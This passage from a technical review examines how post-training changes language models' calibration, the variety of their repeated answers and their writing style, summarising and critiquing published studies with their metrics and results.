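The two prompts differed in more than who gave the answer. When asking for a percentage, for example, the researchers wrote "your answer" in one prompt and "the answer" in the other, which may have contributed to the difference in results. Three of the four options were also wrong by design, so anything that lowered confidence overall would tend to improve the ECE. The pattern held in later tests with open-ended questions and GSM8K problems, though it was usually weaker.

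### When agreement stops revealing errors

A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time, and semantic entropy turns this variation into a number. Researchers group the sampled answers by meaning and calculate

semantic entropy = −sum over groups of (share of answers in group) × ln(share of answers in group)

If ten answers all mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings it is 0.69, and if all ten differ it is 2.30. High values suggest that the model is unsure. (How much answers vary is also of interest apart from correctness, and the next section measures it.)

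Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in tuned models, which is little better than chance. This suggests that tuned models repeat false answers as consistently as true ones. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error, Mistral-7B repeated 68% of its errors unchanged.

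These figures overstate the failure. The paper gives no detailed results behind the 0.78. Its detailed tests of agreement in tuned models used only answers whose token confidence was already at least 0.95. Samples nearly always agree on such answers, whether right or wrong, so agreement does little to distinguish them. Its AUROCs were 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B, while token probability reached 0.66 and 0.72 on the same answers. The researchers also sampled at temperature 0.7, which makes repetition more likely. At temperature 1, the share of Mistral's confident errors that recurred fell to 44%.

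*Mapping from Meaning*, an earlier study, covers both confident and unconfident answers. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They drew 12 answers per question and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, using numerical representations of the text instead of sorting the answers into groups.

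| AUROC | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, 12 answers | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Six wordings, 2 answers each | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

Agreement among the chat version's samples was a worse guide to correctness than agreement among the base model's, but still far better than chance. Spreading the 12 samples over six paraphrases of the question recovered about half of the loss on both sets, and made almost no difference for the base model. This suggests that some of a tuned model's consistency depends on the exact wording of the question. An answer that changes when the question is reworded is suspect, even if it never changes under the original wording. The method also works on models that return only text.

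### Repairing calibration

The easiest fix is temperature scaling. Developers take a set of questions with known answers, find the temperature at which the model's computed confidence best matches its accuracy, and use that temperature whenever they calculate confidence. The model's answers don't have to change. In the earlier example, where the tuned model gave every answer a confidence of 0.95, a temperature of about 2.3 would lower this to 0.78 if each question had two possible answers. The ECE would fall from 0.17 to 0, but the AUROC would stay at 0.50 because temperature scaling can't restore differences in confidence that the model has lost.

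Cox and colleagues found that sampling GPT-3.5's answers at a higher temperature made disagreement among the answers a better guide to errors, but it also lowered accuracy. Paraphrasing the question helped more and did not lower accuracy.

Asking the model to state its confidence is another option when token probabilities are poor or unavailable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. However, when they asked tuned models in the chat format for a percentage, the average ECE was high, at 0.61, although the test included every wrong option, so overconfidence raised the error sharply. Moving the answer into the user's message lowered the ECE by 0.18 on average. This takes one extra query and no retraining. They don't report AUROC, so it's unclear whether the change helps to tell right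 answers from wrong ones or just lowers confidence in both.

Further SFT after reinforcement learning can do both. Xie and colleagues took the instruct version of Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further on seven tasks. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For the others, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They trained three versions on the same data.

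| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Further SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Further reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cut the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by almost 80%. It also improved the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning and DPO each lowered the ECE slightly, and only DPO lowered the AUROC, although the paper's abstract states that both methods made confidence less reliable. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE under these two methods to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap without correcting the model's tendency to be overconfident.

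The source of the SFT examples affected accuracy. Training on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered accuracy on that test from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. The training data also covered all seven test tasks and included practice at judging answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the repair would work on unfamiliar questions.

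Better calibration gave Xie and colleagues more control over when the model looked things up. They had it retrieve documents for a TriviaQA question only if its confidence was below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search from 25% to only 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. With the SFT version, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT version retrieved documents for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it would have gotten by retrieving them for every question.

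Developers can also try to prevent overconfidence during preference training. Leng and colleagues (2025), as described by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often favour confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, and proposed correcting the rewards. Xiao and colleagues (2025) instead add calibration to the goals of fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues modified DPO to cap the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, with a lower cap for prompts on which the starting model was unsure. The standard DPO loss keeps falling as this gap widens, so training keeps widening it without limit. They trained the instruct version of Mistral-7B on 3,000 preference pairs. After eight passes through the data, the model trained with the cap made 1,559 confident errors, 35% fewer than the 2,409 under standard DPO. After one pass, the difference was only 2%. The cap didn't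 fix the starting model's overconfidence, which already produced 1,615 confident errors. Its main benefit was to limit the damage from training on the same preferences many times.

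## Measuring how much repeated answers vary

Tuned models usually vary their answers less than base models do. For an arithmetic problem this is mostly an improvement, since there are many wrong answers and only one right one. For a story, a list of ideas or a question on which people disagree, it can be a loss, because many answers are acceptable and the model keeps giving the same few. Measuring the change requires deciding what counts as a different answer, and then how much of the lost variety was useful.

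### Wording, meaning and logic

The basic procedure is to sample several answers to each of many prompts, score each set for variety, and average the scores. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1 and scored every set in three ways.

To measure lexical diversity, or variety in wording, the researchers count the distinct runs of one to five words in the set of answers. They divide this count by the number that random draws would produce to adjust for length, because longer texts contain more repetition.

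Semantic diversity measures how much the answers differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The similarity of two answers is close to 1 if they mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers.

Logical diversity measures how much answers differ in what they imply. A classifier judges whether one answer implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A set of answers scores higher if it contains more contradictions and fewer implications.

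These measures can disagree. "You should buy the house" and "Purchasing that home is a good idea" use different words but mean nearly the same thing. "You should buy the house" and "You should not buy the house" contradict each other, but they share most of their words, and an embedding model may place them close together.

### The Vendi score

Average similarity becomes hard to interpret when there are many different answers. Suppose a model's answers fall into equally common groups, with answers identical within a group and completely dissimilar between groups. Going from two groups to four raises the average dissimilarity of two random answers from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 20 groups to 40 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.975.

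Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology that doubles in both cases. It gives the effective number of distinct answers in a sample. To calculate it, researchers put the similarity of every pair of answers in a square table, divide each entry by the number of answers, and compute the table's eigenvalues. These are non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and reflect how the answers group together. Writing them as λ,

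Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ × ln λ)

If any two answers are either identical or completely different, the eigenvalues are the shares of each distinct answer, and the score is the exponential of semantic entropy. A model that gives three unrelated answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time scores 2.8, which is its effective number of distinct answers. Ten identical answers score 1 and ten unrelated ones score 10. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so they score 1.38, between the 1 for an identical pair and the 2 for an unrelated pair.

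The score cannot exceed the number of answers in the sample, so comparisons need samples of equal size. It also depends on the similarity measure. Friedman and Dieng advise reporting it alongside a measure of quality, because a model that produced random words would score high on diversity.

### An early comparison of SFT and RLHF

Kirk and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the RLHF summaries. But 16 RLHF summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than 16 from the SFT model. The two sets did not differ meaningfully in logical diversity.

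The researchers also measured how much summaries differed across many posts, using one summary per post. The RLHF model's summaries were slightly more alike here too, which suggests that it favoured a particular style whatever the post. The reward model alone does not explain this, because when the researchers used it to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries for each post, the chosen summaries varied across posts at least as much as ordinary SFT summaries.

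Strengthening the KL penalty lowered both the quality of the summaries and how much they varied for each post. Early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers, and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. The study starts from the SFT model, so it does not measure how much variety SFT itself removes.

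### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, from April 2026, covers 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters: the base model, three stages each of the Think (reasoning) and Instruct versions, and six RL-Zero versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks in summarising, code, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and contested questions. For the Think models, they measured only the final answers, not the reasoning.

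The table shows how each stage changed average semantic diversity, in percentage points of the base model's level.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. On GSM8K the score fell to 1.3, so 16 answers had little more variety than one.

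Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training but lost variety at different stages, most likely because of their SFT data. The Think examples came from only two reasoning models, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. Instruct SFT also started from the Think SFT checkpoint, so its 38-point loss is a net figure. The first round of SFT removed 62 points and the second restored 24.

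SFT can therefore make a model's answers more varied as well as less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that SFT does not inherently reduce variety. Depending on the model and dataset, a model's answers may be more or less varied than the target, and fine-tuning can bring them closer to it in either case. This is to be expected, since SFT trains a model to imitate examples. But the Olmo 3 comparison does not prove that broader data caused the recovery, because retraining a model whose answers have already become less varied might itself have an effect. A direct test would vary only the SFT data.

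A training stage's effect on diversity depends on the stages before it. DPO lowered diversity by 23 points in Instruct, which still had variety to lose, but by only 4 points in Think. On three mathematics and coding tasks, it slightly increased Think's diversity.

The RL-Zero models also improved less, so their results are less favorable to reinforcement learning than they look. They answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K questions correctly on a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. In story writing, they kept nearly all the base model's diversity, but a language-model judge rated their stories no better than the base model's. Diversity also varied with the type of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and those rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%.

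A model's outputs can become more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. On story prompts, Think's lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a study that measured only wording would have reported a large increase in diversity. Some of the lexical gain may come from Think repeating phrases less within a story, as base models often get stuck in loops. The judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories in 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

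A similar problem arises in mathematics, where two solutions can use different words for the same method. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) separates variety in method from variety in wording. It notes that developers who try to preserve diversity during RLVR often reward unlikely text, distance between embeddings or low word overlap, none of which guarantees a different method.

The Olmo 3 researchers also tested whether reasoning before answering makes the Think models' answers uniform. They inserted an empty reasoning block so that the models answered at once. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on the programming test HumanEval, but diversity barely changed, except for a small rise in stories. The loss of variety therefore persists without the reasoning text, though other parts of the format may still contribute. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that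 chat templates make answers to open-ended prompts more alike, even at high temperatures.

All these figures come from sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They would probably differ at temperature 1, which Olmo 3's developers recommend for the base model.

### Separating lost errors from lost ideas

Greater accuracy alone makes a model's answers vary less, because fewer of them are wrong. To separate this effect from a real loss of diversity, the researchers measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones.

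Suppose tuning lowers diversity from 0.30 to 0.15 among all answers, and from 0.20 to 0.11 among correct answers. The drop among correct answers is 0.09, which is 60% of the 0.15 drop among all answers. By this calculation, 60% of the loss comes from correct answers becoming more alike and the other 40% comes from removing errors.

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
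| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57% to 64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On GSM8K, the base model got an average of 8.5 of its 16 answers right, and the correct answers had a Vendi score of 1.7. The tuned models got up to about 15 right, and their correct answers scored between 1.3 and 1.6. Since a larger set can contain more variety, this comparison probably understates how much tuning reduced variety.

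The loss of variety matters to anyone who samples several answers and takes the most common one. Voting this way raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve, but voting also helped the more varied model more when two models started with similar accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model without its reasoning both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. Low variety can also limit pass@k. On HumanEval, Think beat Instruct with a single attempt but scored lower than Instruct with 16.

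Contested questions have no correct answer to filter by. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial topics, Think lost 78% of its semantic diversity, but its answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. It may have continued to express different points of view, or it may only have been inconsistent. Instruct's answers no longer contradicted each other more often than they agreed.

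### When raters prefer familiar text

Under the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions. A reward that treated all good jokes alike would therefore leave a model's choice of jokes unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters do not treat them alike. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and this could give preference data what the paper calls typicality bias. The researchers represent it as

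reward = true quality + α × ln(starting probability)

where α (alpha) is the strength of the bias and the base model serves as the starting model. Putting this reward into the RLHF formula gives

new probability = starting probability^γ × exp(true quality / β) ÷ Z, with γ = 1 + α/β

The logarithm in the reward cancels the exponential in the formula, leaving an extra power of the starting probability. Among equally good answers, training therefore raises each starting probability to the power γ (gamma) and rescales the results, exactly as a temperature of 1/γ would.

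Suppose the model has three equally good jokes, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, so γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing these by their total, 0.16, gives new probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of jokes falls from 2.8 to 1.9, even though the raters preferred some jokes to others only because they were more familiar.

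Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real data using 6,874 pairs of answers from the preference dataset HelpSteer, where both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimated α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that they do so because it is familiar. Raters may prefer the clearer of two equally correct answers, and the clearer one may also be more probable. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, but the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer, so they do not give a value of γ for any real model. Most of the loss in Think happened before preference training, so a bias in preference data cannot explain that part.

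*Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training objective that makes answers as varied as possible while keeping the average reward at a set level. In the simplest version, the ideal probability of an answer depends only on its reward, so the three equally good jokes would each get one-third. In tests on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the method produced more varied answers than standard preference training without lowering their quality. However, the simplest version has no KL penalty to guard against text that the reward model overrates.

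### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling, the remedy Zhang and colleagues propose, needs no training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for, say, five, with a probability for each. The reasoning is that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request, which is the most common joke when the user asks for one joke and a varied list when the user asks for a distribution.

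In creative writing, asking a model for several answers with their probabilities raised semantic diversity to 1.6 to 2.1 times that of direct requests, and human ratings improved by 25.7%. The method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, and larger models gained more than small ones. The researchers found no loss of factual accuracy or safety. When they asked for the name of a US state, direct requests kept producing California and Texas. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out were much closer to how often each state appears in a large pretraining dataset. Asking only for answers with a probability below some threshold increases variety further, but asking for too many answers at once lowers their quality.

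It is less clear how much the probabilities themselves contribute. Zhang and colleagues report that their method also beat a plain request for several answers, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found it no better overall than asking a model to list all the answers it could. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of them in up to 100 attempts when asked only to list answers, and 87% when it also gave probabilities. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92% without probabilities and 94% with them. For factual lists, at least, most of the benefit seems to come from asking for several answers together. Each answer in a single reply can depend on those before it, so the method measures the variety a prompt can produce rather than how much separate answers vary.

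### Random numbers and stated distributions

A request for a random number is a useful test because the right distribution is known in advance. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. The base models gave each number roughly equally often, though 7 came up slightly more. The tuned models gave 7 much more often, and Meta's Instruct version gave it most of the time.

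When the models wrote ten numbers in one reply, the totals became more even, but in an unnatural way. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats. Replies from the base models also most often had three, while those from every tuned model most often had none. People make the same mistake of repeating too little when they try to write random sequences.

West and Potts then had the models play games that reward unpredictability, against an opponent that could see the probability of each move the model might make next. In hide and seek, the model picked one of seven places and the opponent searched one. Scores for the 70-billion-parameter models are wins minus losses, as a percentage of rounds.

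| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3 RLVR | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In a small human evaluation of poems, the base models wrote the most original ones, but the tuned models' poems tended to be more pleasant. Each model received the prompt in its own format, so chat templates may explain part of the difference in all these tests.

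Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same kind of failure when the prompt stated the distribution. They told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. It answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random number from 1 to 100.

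The error is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for distributions with nothing in common, so always answering A in the 70/30 case gives 0.3. Averaged over five tasks, eight different prompts that asked for a single sample had errors between 0.43 and 0.52, even when they included examples, warnings about bias or step-by-step instructions. Two prompts that asked for a description had errors of 0.03.

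That contrast exaggerates how much the model knows, because it can describe a stated distribution by copying the numbers from the prompt. Survey questions provide better evidence because the prompt does not contain the answer. GPT-4o's descriptions of how the public would respond had an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the pooled answers of simulated respondents.

Raising the temperature is unlikely to make repeated answers vary much more. On some tasks, the log-odds between GPT-4o's top two answers were about 14. Getting a 70/30 split from those odds would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

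Post-training makes the problem worse, although base models have it too. On a similar set of five distributions, the average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral's developer says the model was tuned with SFT and without RLHF, so the effect does not require preference training. Llama's tuned version was more accurate than its base version on one of the five distributions, a 70/30 choice.

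Jang and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 after each stage. The error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. More training alone does not seem to be the cause, because a version of Qwen2.5 with continued pretraining, mostly on code, had an error of 0.17, slightly lower than the original base model's. Chat templates cannot fully explain the increase either, because when the base model's weights were blended with the tuned model's, the error grew with the tuned model's share even though the prompt stayed the same.

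### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) also examined whether different models give similar answers. It sampled 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word. The study does not compare base and tuned versions, and it leaves open whether the similarity comes from pretraining data, post-training or something else.

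Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They mapped 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and saw a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each of 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some answers offered several metaphors, and there were many rarer comparisons. In data from 43 of the original models, the river appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in only 3.3%.

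The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but these figures hardly show that the models are varied. Much of the long tail comes from five models that tended to offer several metaphors to choose from. Among answers that settled on one, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.9. A stronger objection is that time was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so it represents them poorly.

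The two papers also use different baselines. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests have similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.8 look high. But answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times as many, so some excess similarity remains under the stricter baseline. Neither paper includes a sample of human answers, and people may also compare time to a river more often than to anything else.

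The high baseline similarity also affects the Vendi score. If 16 answers expressed 16 different ideas but every pair had a similarity of 0.7, the score would be about 3.9. A low score from embeddings therefore can't be read as a literal count of ideas, but a fall between two models on the same prompts is still informative.

The last disagreement is over remedies. *Artificial Hivemind*, as quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues, concluded from the failure of one sampling method that the solution had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues instead tried five rewordings of the request, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised the diversity of the embeddings, and the best ones cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance,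 and the number of unclassifiable answers doubled. Prompting clearly changes the measurements, but whether it produces more ideas is less certain. The researchers also did not check whether the metaphors were any good.

The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious on all three points. Jiang and colleagues describe the clusters as two visually prominent regions of the map, say the comparison with unrelated requests is only a reference for the scale, and present training as one part of a broader solution.

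## Measuring changes in wording, grammar, formatting and length

Fine-tuning changes both the style of a typical answer and how much answers vary. Tuned models tend to use denser and more formal grammar than base models, while their punctuation and layout depend heavily on who trained them. Researchers measure these changes by counting features of the text, a method called stylometry. Comparing texts fairly is harder than counting their features, because subject, genre, prompt and length all affect the counts.

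### Continuing the same human texts

The most direct method compares how a base model, its tuned version and a person continue the same text. The experimenter splits each human-written text in two and gives both models the first part to continue. The second part, which neither model sees, is the human continuation. Software then counts features in all three continuations and converts the counts to rates per 1,000 words. For example, six contractions in a 400-word continuation are a rate of 15.

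The human texts used for comparison have to come from the same genre as the model's outputs. News reports contain few contractions and film scripts contain many, so a model that wrote flawless news reports would appear to use too few contractions when compared with a general collection of texts.

Many studies use the 67 features from linguist Douglas Biber's 1988 study of how genres of English differ. One is the present participial clause, which adds an action with an "-ing" verb, as in "The company closed the plant, leaving 300 people without work." Another is nominalization, which turns a verb or adjective into a noun, as in "announcement" from "announce" or "flexibility" from "flexible". Both are typical of dense, informational prose, while first-person pronouns and contractions are more typical of conversation.

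### Grammar that tuned models overuse

Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, applied this method to six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and both base and tuned versions of Llama. Each model received 500 words of human text and wrote the next 500. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises the results. Compared with people, tuned models used present participial clauses 2 to 5 times as often and nominalizations 1.5 to 2 times as often, while the base Llama models came closer to human writing. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate.

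A small relative increase in a common feature can be more noticeable than a large one in a rare feature. If people use a word once in a million words and a model uses it a hundred times as often, it appears in about one in 20 of the model's 500-word texts. Participial clauses are much more common in human writing, so doubling their frequency affects many more sentences.

The researchers also trained a classifier to identify which of seven sources (humans and the six models) had written a text. Using 66 of Biber's features, it was right 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing. The journal version, *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), reports that tuned models differed from people more than base models did, and that the differences persisted in larger models.

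Other studies find similar features in AI text but don't compare it with text from a base model, so they can't show that tuning is responsible. In *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026), AI text had more present participles and nominalizations than reports by students or experts, so the models were not simply writing like experts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with AI had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves.

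*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more negations and adverbial clauses in AI paraphrases of scientific text than in the originals. Most negations are not part of the "not X but Y" contrast that many readers associate with AI, so counting negations does not show how often models use it. Measuring it requires a separate search, with people checking a sample of the matches.

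### Scoring the distance from human style

Features that often occur together can be combined into a dimension of style. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are both common in stories, so a text with many of each scores high on Biber's narrative dimension. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) uses six such dimensions to compare the output of 16 models with British English texts from many genres. The models received the first 500 words of each text.

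Human writing also changes between the beginning of a text and the rest, so the benchmark uses that change as a yardstick:

score on a dimension = average of (human continuation − model continuation) ÷ standard error of (human continuation − human opening)

The overall score is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. A model that is 3 standard errors away from people on one dimension, 4 on another and 0 on the rest scores 5.

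The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts. Its overall shift was about as large as the difference between the two parts of the human texts. OpenAI's old base model davinci-002 was also close. Most other models wrote more informational prose and referred to things more explicitly, relying less on words such as "now" whose meaning depends on the situation.

Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat version with a version that continues text. On the informational and narrative dimensions, the two differed mainly in fiction and were much the same in press and academic texts. An average over all genres would hide this variation. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the text-continuing version had also been through RLHF.

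Prompts can change style too. Base models continued the texts without instructions, but tuned models tended to summarise or evaluate them, so the researchers told the tuned models to continue in the same style. When they replaced this short instruction with ChatGPT's long system prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's style became closer to GPT-4's than to its own under the short instruction. The tuned Llama model also failed completely on some texts, so its average reflects these failures as well as its style.

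Temperature made little difference for most models, but the text-continuing version of GPT-3.5 Turbo did very well at temperature 1 and ranked second to last at temperature 0. Testing at least two temperatures is an easy way to check for such differences.

The models did much worse in Czech. The best of them, Claude 3 Opus, scored about 40, and hardly any model scored worse than that in English. The size of this gap is uncertain because the same shift gives a higher score in a larger collection, where standard errors are smaller. No base model worked properly in Czech, so the evidence for the advantage of base models comes only from English.

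### Two generations of models writing news

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared six base models from 2023 with six newer tuned models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The models wrote opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles, given the headline and the first three words. The researchers analysed every sentence with a detailed computer grammar of English. The table gives the range within each group of models.

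| | People, 2023 | Base models, 2023 | People, 2025 | Tuned models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length, in tokens | 22.3 | 18.2–19.4 | 22.2 | 25.6–29.9 |
| Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | 33% | 35–39% | 32% | 1–4% |
| Sentence fragments | 13% | 10–13% | 12% | 2% |
| Sentences the grammar could analyse | 93.4% | 96.4–97.7% | 94.8% | 97.9–98.5% |

Short sentences almost disappeared from the newer models' output, while human news writing barely changed. The older models used a narrower range of grammatical constructions than people did, and the newer models' range was narrower still. The older models used a wider range of word types than people did, but the newer ones lost much of that variety. The researchers suggest that the newer models avoid specifics such as names, dates and quantities. GPT-4o also wrote very few quotations, which are common in real news.

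The study can't show how much of this is due to tuning, because the two groups contain different models and the newer ones received a different prompt. That prompt asked for a single paragraph with a limited number of sentences, such as two or three, which encourages long sentences. The two versions of Mistral 7B are the closest to a matched pair. Their average sentence length rose from 18.4 to 25.9 tokens, but they came from different releases and also had different prompts.

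### Em dashes and markdown

Many people treat frequent em dashes as a sign of AI writing. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counted them in essays by twelve tuned models, along with markdown features such as headings, bullet points and bold text. Markdown marks layout with ordinary characters, such as a # before a heading. Most of the models wrote ten essays of about 1,000 words, then ten more after being told to use plain prose without markdown. The table shows rates per 1,000 words for seven of the models.

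| Model | Em dashes, ordinary prompt | Em dashes, plain prose | Markdown, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, with a range of 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1's rate is well above their average but within their range. An essay without em dashes could also easily have come from an AI.

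When instructed to write plain prose, these models produced no markdown. Claude Opus 4.6 also nearly stopped using em dashes, but GPT-4.1 kept most of them. In a separate test that explicitly banned em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words.

Freeburg had one matched pair of base and tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, and tuning lowered its em dash rate from 0.49 to zero. GPT-4.1 reached 14.03 on three topics with a target of 5,000 words. Freeburg concludes that Meta's tuning suppresses em dashes while OpenAI's amplifies them. The study had no OpenAI base model, so it did not measure any amplification, but the direction of the effect may well depend on the developer. The sevenfold difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 is better evidence that a developer's choices matter, although the two models may also differ in pretraining.

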